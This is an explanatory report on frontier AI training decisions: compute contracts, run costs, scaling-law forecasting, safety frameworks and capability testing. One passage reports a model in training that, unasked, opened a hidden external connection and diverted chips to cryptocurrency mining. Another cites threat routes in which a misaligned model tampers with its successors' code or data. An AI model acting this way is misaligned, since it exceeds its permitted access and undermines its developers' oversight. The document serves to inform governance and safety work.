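# Who decides to train a frontier AI model, and what they know at the time

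## What is decided when a company trains a frontier model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, and each new one takes months of work on some of the largest computer installations in the world. A company commits to building one through many smaller decisions over several years, rather than at a single meeting where the whole project could be approved or rejected. Some of the people who make these decisions are thinking about electricity supply rather than any particular model. Both who decides and what they know therefore depend on the decision in question.

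Training a model is also separate from releasing it to customers. A company can train a model and never release it, and a rule that forbids release may still allow training.

### How a company builds a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts these weights. Engineers write the training procedure but don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so a developer has to test its model to find out what it can do.

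Researchers first train many small, cheap models to compare designs and mixtures of data. They also use the results to forecast how a much larger model will perform, based on statistical regularities called scaling laws.

Pretraining comes next. The model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data, piece by piece, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. For a frontier model, this takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips working together. Engineers measure the size of the job by its compute, the amount of calculation involved, counted in single steps of arithmetic called floating-point operations (FLOP). The system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point in training, which people can test or return to.

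A pretrained model contains a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, such as repairing software, and a grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers once treated this as a short finishing step but now spend far more compute on it because it trains models to carry out long tasks. One pretrained model can go through several different rounds of reinforcement learning and yield several products, so the date when "training ended" is partly a matter of convention.

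Testing covers useful abilities and dangerous ones, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Internal deployment, the use of the model by the company's own staff, often begins before any public release. Companies usually release a model through an app or a programming interface, and can later withdraw access. Some developers publish the weights instead, which they cannot take back. These last stages don't follow a strict order. For example, staff may be using one checkpoint while reinforcement learning continues on the next.

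### The contracts come first

The first decision is to secure computing capacity, long before anyone has designed the model that will use it. The fullest public account of such a decision is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

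Anthropic rents most of its infrastructure. According to its IPO filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), the company buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Its leases on equipment from the chip supplier Broadcom run for five years, and some of its power and data-centre arrangements run for 20. In its newer projects, Anthropic commits to the building first and chooses the chips later. The 20-year deals include take-or-pay terms, which require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, and Anthropic also bears fuel costs without a cap. A 20-year power contract signed in 2026 will therefore outlast several generations of chips, and presumably many models that have not yet been planned.

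The chief executive and the heads of finance and infrastructure normally negotiate deals of this size, and the board approves the largest. They have to do this without knowing what demand will be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that too little capacity sends customers to competitors and too much leaves the company unable to pay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. This forecast is about revenue and need not involve any view about how dangerous the models will be.

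Published totals for Anthropic's payment commitments differ by about a factor of two. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor, gives $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds $125–150 billion to that figure for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and arrived at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

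Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Anthropic reported its purchase commitments, meaning fixed or minimum payments, separately from signed leases that had not yet started. It left the estimate for 2028–2031 out of its table of commitments and described deals made after June 30 separately. Some of these measures overlap, as Global Data Center Hub points out, so adding them up gives the wrong total. The October filing left the overall total blank. Anthropic filled it in on November 2 with $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and an amendment on November 10 raised it to $900.9 billion. That is the best current figure, and substantially all of it is for compute and infrastructure. Semafor's $417 billion covers less than half of these obligations.

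These promises are also very recent. By Global Data Center Hub's figures, Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to at most about $105 billion on December 31, 2025. Six months later, the purchase commitments stood at $265.6 billion and the unstarted leases at $321.4 billion. Forlini therefore cannot be right to date the $417 billion to December 31, 2025.

Some compute contracts are harder to back out of than others. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). By contrast, a May 2026 deal with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month, let either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor profile of the company. Later deals, perhaps on other terms, raised the SpaceX total to as much as $120.5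 billion through 2029. Anthropic also used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. It said this compute cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and the expense helped push the company into an operating loss.

A contract of this kind obliges Anthropic to pay, but not to train a given model. The company says it has more customer demand than compute, so it could use capacity withheld from a training run to serve customers instead, at least for a while. The pressure to train is indirect and comes from the need for revenue. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, or about $194 million a day. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. A developer in that position can afford to cancel one run, but would find it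 much harder to go without better models for several years while its rivals kept improving theirs.

### What one run costs

Each of these sums covers more than the cost of a single model. The contracts cover serving customers as well as research, and the research budget includes experiments, failures and many models. Developers do not publish the cost of a single frontier training run, so any figure for it is an inference.

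One way to estimate it starts from Anthropic's research spending. Kahn puts computing and infrastructure for research and development at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Global Data Center Hub gives $8.9 billion for all compute and infrastructure expense in the same six months. Research spending can't exceed the total that includes it, so at least one of the two figures must be mislabeled. If the lower total is right, subtracting the $2.4 billion that Kahn reports as the cost of serving customers leaves about $6.5 billion. The research figure for the half-year is therefore somewhere between $6.5 billion and $9.7 billion.

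Only a minority of such spending probably goes into finished models. The research group Epoch AI reached that conclusion about OpenAI's 2024 spending in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025). If one large run takes a tenth of a half-year's research compute, it costs between $650 million and $970 million; if it takes three tenths, it costs about $2 billion to $3 billion. The one-tenth share is a guess, but the resulting range is close to an older, independent projection. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027.

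A reasonable current estimate for a run is therefore about $1 billion, though it could plausibly be anywhere from a few hundred million to $3 billion. Over three months, $1 billion is roughly $11 million a day. Abandoning such a run halfway would waste a lot of money, though little compared with the $70.7 billion due within the year, and the lost months may well hurt the company more than the lost money.

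### From capacity to a finished model

Once a company has computing capacity, it must divide the same chips among serving customers, small experiments, pretraining, reinforcement learning and safety testing. The chief executive and the heads of research normally set the shares and revise them often. This is one of the easier decisions to reverse, since a company can move chips between teams in days or weeks, though doing so interrupts the work of the team that loses them. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, and Forlini describes software, developed over years, that assigns work among them. The allocation still affects what people will know later, because a team without compute cannot run its tests.

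The researchers who lead pretraining make most of the decisions about data and design. Before the training run starts, they can change these decisions after some more small experiments. Once it is under way, engineers can still alter the mixture of data, but a basic change to the network's structure usually means starting again. Some of these decisions also affect safety, though outsiders seldom notice them. For example, a team that wants a model to know little about dangerous pathogens can leave the relevant papers out of the pretraining data, which is easier and more reliable than removing that knowledge later.

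The next step is launching the training run, which looks most like "the decision to train". The research leadership normally makes this decision, with the chief executive's agreement for the largest runs. A launch is technically easy to reverse, because an engineer can stop the job within minutes and the last checkpoint survives. Reversing it on the first day costs almost nothing beyond the money spent on preparation. After that, the cost grows daily, as does the disruption to every team that has planned around the new model.

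Continuing a training run is also a decision, though it rarely looks like one. The run goes on unless somebody intervenes. The engineers in charge watch how well the model predicts its data and step in when something goes wrong. *PaLM* (2022), Google's account of an earlier large language model, describes one such case. When the model's errors suddenly spiked, the engineers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the spike, skipped a few hundred batches of data and carried on. Engineers routinely pause and rewind runs for technical reasons like this. Doing so for safety reasons would take the same few commands, but somebody must first have tested the checkpoint for danger, understood the result and had the authority to interrupt the run.

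The move from pretraining to reinforcement learning is a natural point to pause and reconsider, since the pretrained model is complete and the next stage has not begun. The leaders of the reinforcement learning teams normally decide to make the move, together with whoever is responsible for the product. If the new stage goes badly, the team can discard its results and start again from the pretrained checkpoint. But as long as the company keeps that checkpoint, any decision to halt is also less final, because later leaders can resume from it.

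### Why training matters before release

There are three reasons to think a model could do harm before customers have it. A company may therefore need to take care when it decides what to train, as well as when it releases a model.

The model's weights are a file that thieves can copy, and this risk begins with the first capable checkpoint. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

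Staff also use new models before the public does, often to write code and help with research, including research on the next model. They may give a model access to internal systems that no customer could reach. This can speed up work a lot. In the amendment of November 2, Rijo reports, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Eight days later the company said it had met that definition, based on what it expected from future models. Because these speed-ups come from use inside the company, a rule that applies only at release does not cover them.

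Finally, a model can act harmfully while it is still in training. Reinforcement learning for long tasks requires the model to run programs and use tools, sometimes with a network connection, over a huge number of attempts that no person watches. Wang and colleagues, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, reported an example in *Let It Flow* (2025). After security alerts, they discovered that a model in training had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted chips to mining cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either. The damage was small, but it came from the training process, so a review before release would have been too late to prevent it.

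### Safety frameworks and the four rights

Companies address such risks in writing mainly through safety frameworks, published policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards and decisions. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The evaluation group METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven promised to protect model weights against theft. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for halting deployment but not development. OpenAI's policy required safeguards before deployment and security controls during development for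 models at its "High" threshold. At the more severe "Critical" threshold, it required safeguards during development whether or not the company planned to deploy the model. These counts are as of December 2025, and companies revise their policies often.

When a framework calls for a halt, a person or body still needs the authority to order one. People often use "oversight" to refer to four different rights. The right to decide is the right to determine whether a run starts or continues. A veto is the right to block that decision in a way that others cannot simply override. A right to advise entitles its holder to be heard, but the decider need not follow the advice. A right to be informed entitles its holder only to be told of the decision, perhaps after it has been made.

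A person or group may have a particular power over one of these decisions but not the others. A committee that can veto a release may have only an advisory role in training. A board that approved a data-centre lease three years ago did not thereby approve the model now being trained there. A director who hears of a run in its second week can no longer influence whether it starts, but could still influence whether it continues. A veto is also of little use to someone who never learns about the decision it covers.

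The power to appoint the people who make these decisions is separate from the power to make them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. This does not by itself entitle the trustees to stop a training run, or even to hear about one before it starts.

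## What can be predicted about a model before it is trained?

People who approve a training run have to rely on forecasts because the model doesn't exist yet. Researchers are good at forecasting how accurately the finished model will predict text. They can also forecast scores on some familiar tests, but with larger errors. The public record contains little better than informed guesses about the dangerous abilities that safety frameworks cover.

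### Loss and the scaling law

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. That is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a 50% chance, and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. The average over a large body of text is the model's loss, and lower is better. (Perplexity, which OpenAI has proposed as a common measure across companies, is e raised to the power of the loss.)

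Loss falls along a smooth curve as models and datasets grow. The best-known formula for the curve comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another name for weights), and fitted this equation to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

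Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

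Training compute (C) can be estimated from the same two quantities, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D), as C ≈ 6ND. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail and got totals within about 10% of this rule.

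A company with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. Doubling the number of parameters, N, means halving the number of training tokens, D. The split is best when a small shift either way gains as much as it loses, which happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that if α and β are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues put this ratio at about 20. They tested it by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher with a quarter as many parameters.

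The published constants were nevertheless wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart, refitted the equation and got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The published constants differed partly because β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the billions. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the published ones imply about 70, which contradicts the results of the DeepMind paper's other methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

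The same fault made the original error bars far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that error bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports that a second reading of the chart gave an interval more than forty times wider than the published one. The second reading also supported the main finding, that model size and data should grow together.

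The table below applies both sets of constants to three runs, each with 20 tokens per parameter. The original constants are the unrounded ones.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times smaller than Chinchilla | 2.2 billion | 44 billion | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.92 | 1.97 |
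| 100 times larger than Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |

For Chinchilla, 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With the corrected constants, the size term is 482/(70 billion)^0.348, or 0.081, and the data term is 2,085/(1.4 trillion)^0.366, or 0.075. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.97.

The two fits agree on the smallest run, which is within the range of the original experiments, but diverge on larger ones. The gap of 0.08 in the last row is almost as large as the entire reduction in loss from multiplying Chinchilla's compute by 100, which is about 0.09 on the corrected constants. The original constants give a loss of 1.81 for the largest run, which should be impossible because it is below the corrected value of E.

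Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested this weakness. The Chinchilla formula described DeepMind's data well when they fitted it to all the runs. When they fitted it only to runs that used less compute, its predictions got worse for runs across a fiftyfold gap in compute. Their own model, which also accounts for batch size (the amount of data processed between weight updates), predicted losses better than the formula at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs they fitted it to. However, their largest runs used about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

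The constants also apply only to the data and network design they were fitted on, so a team that changes either has to run new small experiments and fit them again. And companies don't always want the split that minimises loss. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, many developers train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run for customers.

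### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a well-known forecast of a model's final loss. OpenAI had built its training software so that large runs would behave like small ones, partly because tuning a run of GPT-4's size by trial and error was impractical. It then fitted a curve relating loss to compute, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. OpenAI reported "high accuracy" and showed the result in a chart, but gave no error figure and did not disclose GPT-4's training compute.

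OpenAI made this prediction without using any partial results from the run, but did so shortly after the run started, too late to inform the decision to launch it.

The second prediction was about programming skill, measured by the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model's pass rate is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell with compute, roughly following a power law, and it extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. OpenAI said its predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

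The method works only for problems that small models sometimes solve. If a small model fails all of a thousand attempts at a problem, its true pass rate could be one in ten thousand or one in a billion, so there is no measured rate to extrapolate from. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Predicting results on those would be most like predicting whether a new model will do something that no earlier model could, which is what a safety team wants to know.

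OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. One was hindsight neglect, a task in which a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds rather than the outcome. Earlier models had got worse at it as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did very well. The company planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

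### Why predicted loss does not give predicted skills

Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the typical probability a model gives to the right token from about 14% to about 15%. That figure alone doesn't show whether the larger model can repair a program or help someone make a pathogen.

Task performance is hard to predict partly because a useful task has many steps, and one mistake can ruin it. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and each must be right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 12% of the time. At 95% it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82%. As the error rate per step falls smoothly from 10% to 1%, the model goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time would finish fewer than one task in a thousand, so it would score zero on a test of ordinary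 length.

The choice of metric can add noise. A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the right answer more probability than each of the wrong ones. A model might raise the right answer from 20% to 30% while raising one wrong answer from 15% to 35%. It has learned something, but its score on that question goes from right to wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to this movement of probability among wrong answers, which loss on the right answer doesn't capture.

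Two models with nearly the same loss can also have different skills, according to earlier experiments described in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). Even a model with clearly lower loss can do worse on some subjects. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

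Other evidence, however, suggests that a model's loss is enough to predict its benchmark results, regardless of how the model reached that loss. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), researchers plotted benchmark results against loss for models of several sizes, trained on data prepared in several ways, and all the models fell on a single curve. But the models were small to medium in size, and the accuracy curve averaged five tests, which can hide changes in any one skill. On harder tests such as HumanEval, the models scored close to chance, so the researchers measured how well the models predicted the correct answer instead of how often they produced it. The results are good evidence that average performance follows loss, but much weaker evidence that a rare skill at the edge of what models can do will follow it too.

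A model's performance also depends on what happens after pretraining. The same weights perform differently depending on the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. Further training also changes the weights. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this can shift scores a lot without adding any pretraining compute. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining, but a forecast based only on pretraining would now miss much of what reinforcement learning adds.

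### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) drew wide attention to abilities that could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' results. The paper called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

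Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit instead, performance often improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed cases in one large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics.

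The 20-step example above shows how both sides can be describing the same model, because success on each step can rise smoothly while success on the whole task jumps. Which measure matters depends on the use. Success on the whole task matters to someone who wants working software or a working weapon.

A finer measurement can settle some cases. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes sampling from a model until it succeeds, so that a success rate of one in 100,000 can be distinguished from zero. If every token in the right answer becomes more likely at a steady rate as models grow, the chance of a complete success should follow exp(−cN^−α), where N is model size and c depends on the task. The formula worked well for a code-generation test on a model with 2.4 billion parameters. But the paper also reports tasks on which improvement accelerated with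 scale in a way the formula could not fit. So the choice of metric explains many of the jumps, though probably not all.

This dispute matters less than it might seem to somebody approving a training run. Researchers can often find a smooth measure once a large model has shown the ability, but forecasting the ability requires knowing the right measure beforehand, along with the level at which the ability becomes useful or dangerous.

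### Forecasting benchmark scores

Researchers usually predict a model's test score in two steps. They first predict its loss on the correct answers, then convert that loss into a score. Bhagia and colleagues tried this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2025). They trained a series of small models with about 1% of the compute used for two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points of the targets' actual accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others. The tests with large errors were often those where scores fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next.

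More recent work has found the same instability, especially in small models, which are the ones forecasters have to use. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on single tests varies considerably between checkpoints, while a measure based on the probability of the right answer gives smoother trends.

The second step, from loss to score, usually relies on two assumptions described in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), that a single average loss is enough to predict the score on every test and that scores follow an S-shaped curve from chance up to a ceiling. The paper replaces both with a small neural network that takes in the losses on individual tokens and the model's past scores and predicts a range of later scores. Because this method needs results from a model already in training, it could help developers decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to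 start one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a method that takes less compute and ranks models by how well they predict the steps in experts' solutions, but doesn't forecast their scores.

People can also forecast the field as a whole. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% a year later. Chinchilla passed both figures in March 2022, with 67.6%. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) came closer. It extrapolated from past models and predicted that the best systems would solve 87% of a set of real software repairs, SWE-bench Verified, by the beginning of 2026. The best reported score by then was about 81%. For the same generation of models in a simple set-up, the paper predicted only 54%. The 33-point gap shows how much the predicted score depends on the tools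 and instructions around a model. These forecasts are for a date rather than a particular training run, so a company can't use them to predict what its next model will be able to do.

### Reinforcement learning has its own curve

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri and colleagues, 2025), the largest public study of how reinforcement learning scales, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to compare training methods. Performance followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased, rising slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off towards a ceiling. Because some choices of method changed the ceiling and others changed how fast a model approached it, a method that was ahead early on could end up behind.

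The researchers tested the curve by fitting it to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours and extending it over the second half. The prediction closely matched the results, and they put the uncertainty in the ceiling at about two percentage points. But they extrapolated only by a factor of two, whereas OpenAI had extrapolated GPT-4's loss by a factor of 10,000. Their prediction also required data from the early part of the run itself. The experiment mainly measured success on held-out mathematics problems similar to those in training, and did not examine whether the model would become better at something else, such as breaking into computers.

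Reinforcement learning now contributes much of a model's skill at long tasks, but it has a shorter record of prediction than pretraining. A company can learn a good deal from the first part of a reinforcement learning run, but only if it is willing to decide separately whether to continue.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic once tried to use these forecasts to maintain a margin of safety. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), the company committed to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the security measures protecting it, whether or not the company planned to release the model.

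The policy measured progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware. If a new run uses twice as much FLOP as the last and the methods are twice as efficient, effective compute has risen fourfold. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise, even in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the warning level and the dangerous level.

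Together, these numbers leave time for testing before a model becomes dangerous. If we set the effective compute of the last tested model to 1, the next test comes at 4. In the worst case, the last model fell just short of the warning level, which puts the danger level at about 6. A run that proceeds at a constant speed and reaches 4 on day 60 will reach 6 on day 90, so the testers have a month to get their results while training continues.

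All this requires knowing which test result corresponds to a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. Suppose that success on a dangerous task follows the kind of curve OpenAI used for HumanEval, with −log(pass rate) falling as C^−k, and that a model now succeeds 1% of the time. For illustration, if k is 0.3, six times as much effective compute raises the success rate to about 7%, and if k is 0.6, to about 21%. To estimate k well enough to distinguish these cases, the company would need accurate results from weaker models that almost always fail. It would also have to decide whether 7% or 21% is the dangerous level, which no scaling law can determine.

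Anthropic ran into this problem within a year. In notes from October 2024, on a page it still updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company said it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. It also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Leaving these out can make a model seem further from dangerous abilities than it is.

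The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), dropped the numerical buffer. According to its change log, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise one. The company kept the fourfold interval as a trigger for comprehensive testing, and lengthened the three-month interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed tests. In place of the buffer, the company asked for an argument that the model was far enough from each capability threshold. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase.

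I think dropping the number was honest, since the company could not show that the buffer existed. But a fixed margin gave outsiders something to check, and "far enough" leaves much more to the reviewer's judgment.

The forecasts changed too. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised an internal forecast before each training run, including the likelihood that the model would reach the next level of danger. The forecast's stated purpose was to inform people such as executives and the board, and it did not bind them. The 2024 policy called for informal forecasts at each round of comprehensive testing, covering the period until the next round. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledged that the company could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold.

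## What is known about a model's risks when training starts?

When a training run starts, there is no model to test. The people who approve the run can study the company's earlier models and check its existing defences, but they can only extrapolate from these to the new model's dangers. Direct evidence comes in stages over the following months.

| Decision | Evidence that can exist by then | What is still missing |
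|---|---|---|
| Launching the run | Tests of earlier models, threat analyses, forecasts, and the current state of security and other safeguards | Any test of the model itself |
| Continuing from a mid-run checkpoint | The loss so far, capability tests on the checkpoint, and logs of its behaviour during reinforcement learning | The effect of the training still to come |
| Internal deployment | Capability tests and an alignment assessment of a nearly finished model | Its behaviour over months of real work with access to company systems |
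| Public release | Fuller tests, outside testers' findings, experience from internal use, and tests of the safeguards | How the public will use the model, and any behaviour too rare for testers to have seen |

These are the most a company could have at each point. If nobody runs the tests in time, it has less.

A threat analysis works out who or what might cause a catastrophe with a model, by which steps, and what the model would have to contribute. A company can write one before training starts because it doesn't require the finished model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight routes by which a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could help bring about a catastrophe. In two of them, a model already in use tampers with its successors' code or training data. A training run's risks therefore depend partly on the older models that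 help to prepare it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model, Model 2, to write software and generate training data.

Earlier models are also the main evidence about the new one. Anthropic argued in August, partly from its experience with previous models, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. That inference is reasonable when the next model is a small step up, but it weakens as the step gets larger. Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its argument, saying that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

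The state of the safeguards is what managers can know best when training starts. They can already check how well the company protects its model weights, but how much protection the new model needs depends on how capable it turns out to be.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do when skilled people try to get the most out of it. Testers start from a threat analysis and look for a step that currently stops most would-be attackers. They build a harmless or partial stand-in for that step, such as a set of expert questions, a computer network to break into, or a trial in which some people work with the model's help and others without it. To bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation, they may switch off its refusals, give it tools and let it make many attempts. Finally, they compare the result with a level that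 would cause concern.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers did a good job of drawing out the model's abilities. A page of online notes titled *METR* summarises METR's tests of a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release in April 2026. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning problem, work that METR thought would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had found two. METR also saw the model judge ideas poorly, but it had limited time for testing, so the result is better read as a minimum for what the model could do.

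Tests for dangerous capabilities use tasks that are easier than the real-world tasks they stand in for. A model that answers hard questions about viruses, for example, might still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. The tests are therefore most informative about weak models, which fail even the easier tasks. Once a model passes, testers can no longer rule out the danger, but they haven't shown that it is real.

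Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger protections, known as ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but could not clearly rule it out as it had for every earlier model. In one trial in the model's technical report, people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as a control group did without it. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections as a precaution and released the model the same day.

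That decision governed release and the security of the weights, not training. It rested on tests that nobody could have run when training started, but Anthropic began preparing before it had the results. In October 2024, seven months before the decision, it described the safeguards its teams were building, including classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. A company can prepare this way for any training run. If safeguards take months to build and a test result takes weeks, the company has to start building them before it knows whether the model will need them.

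The same difficulty then arose with research automation. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, then defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

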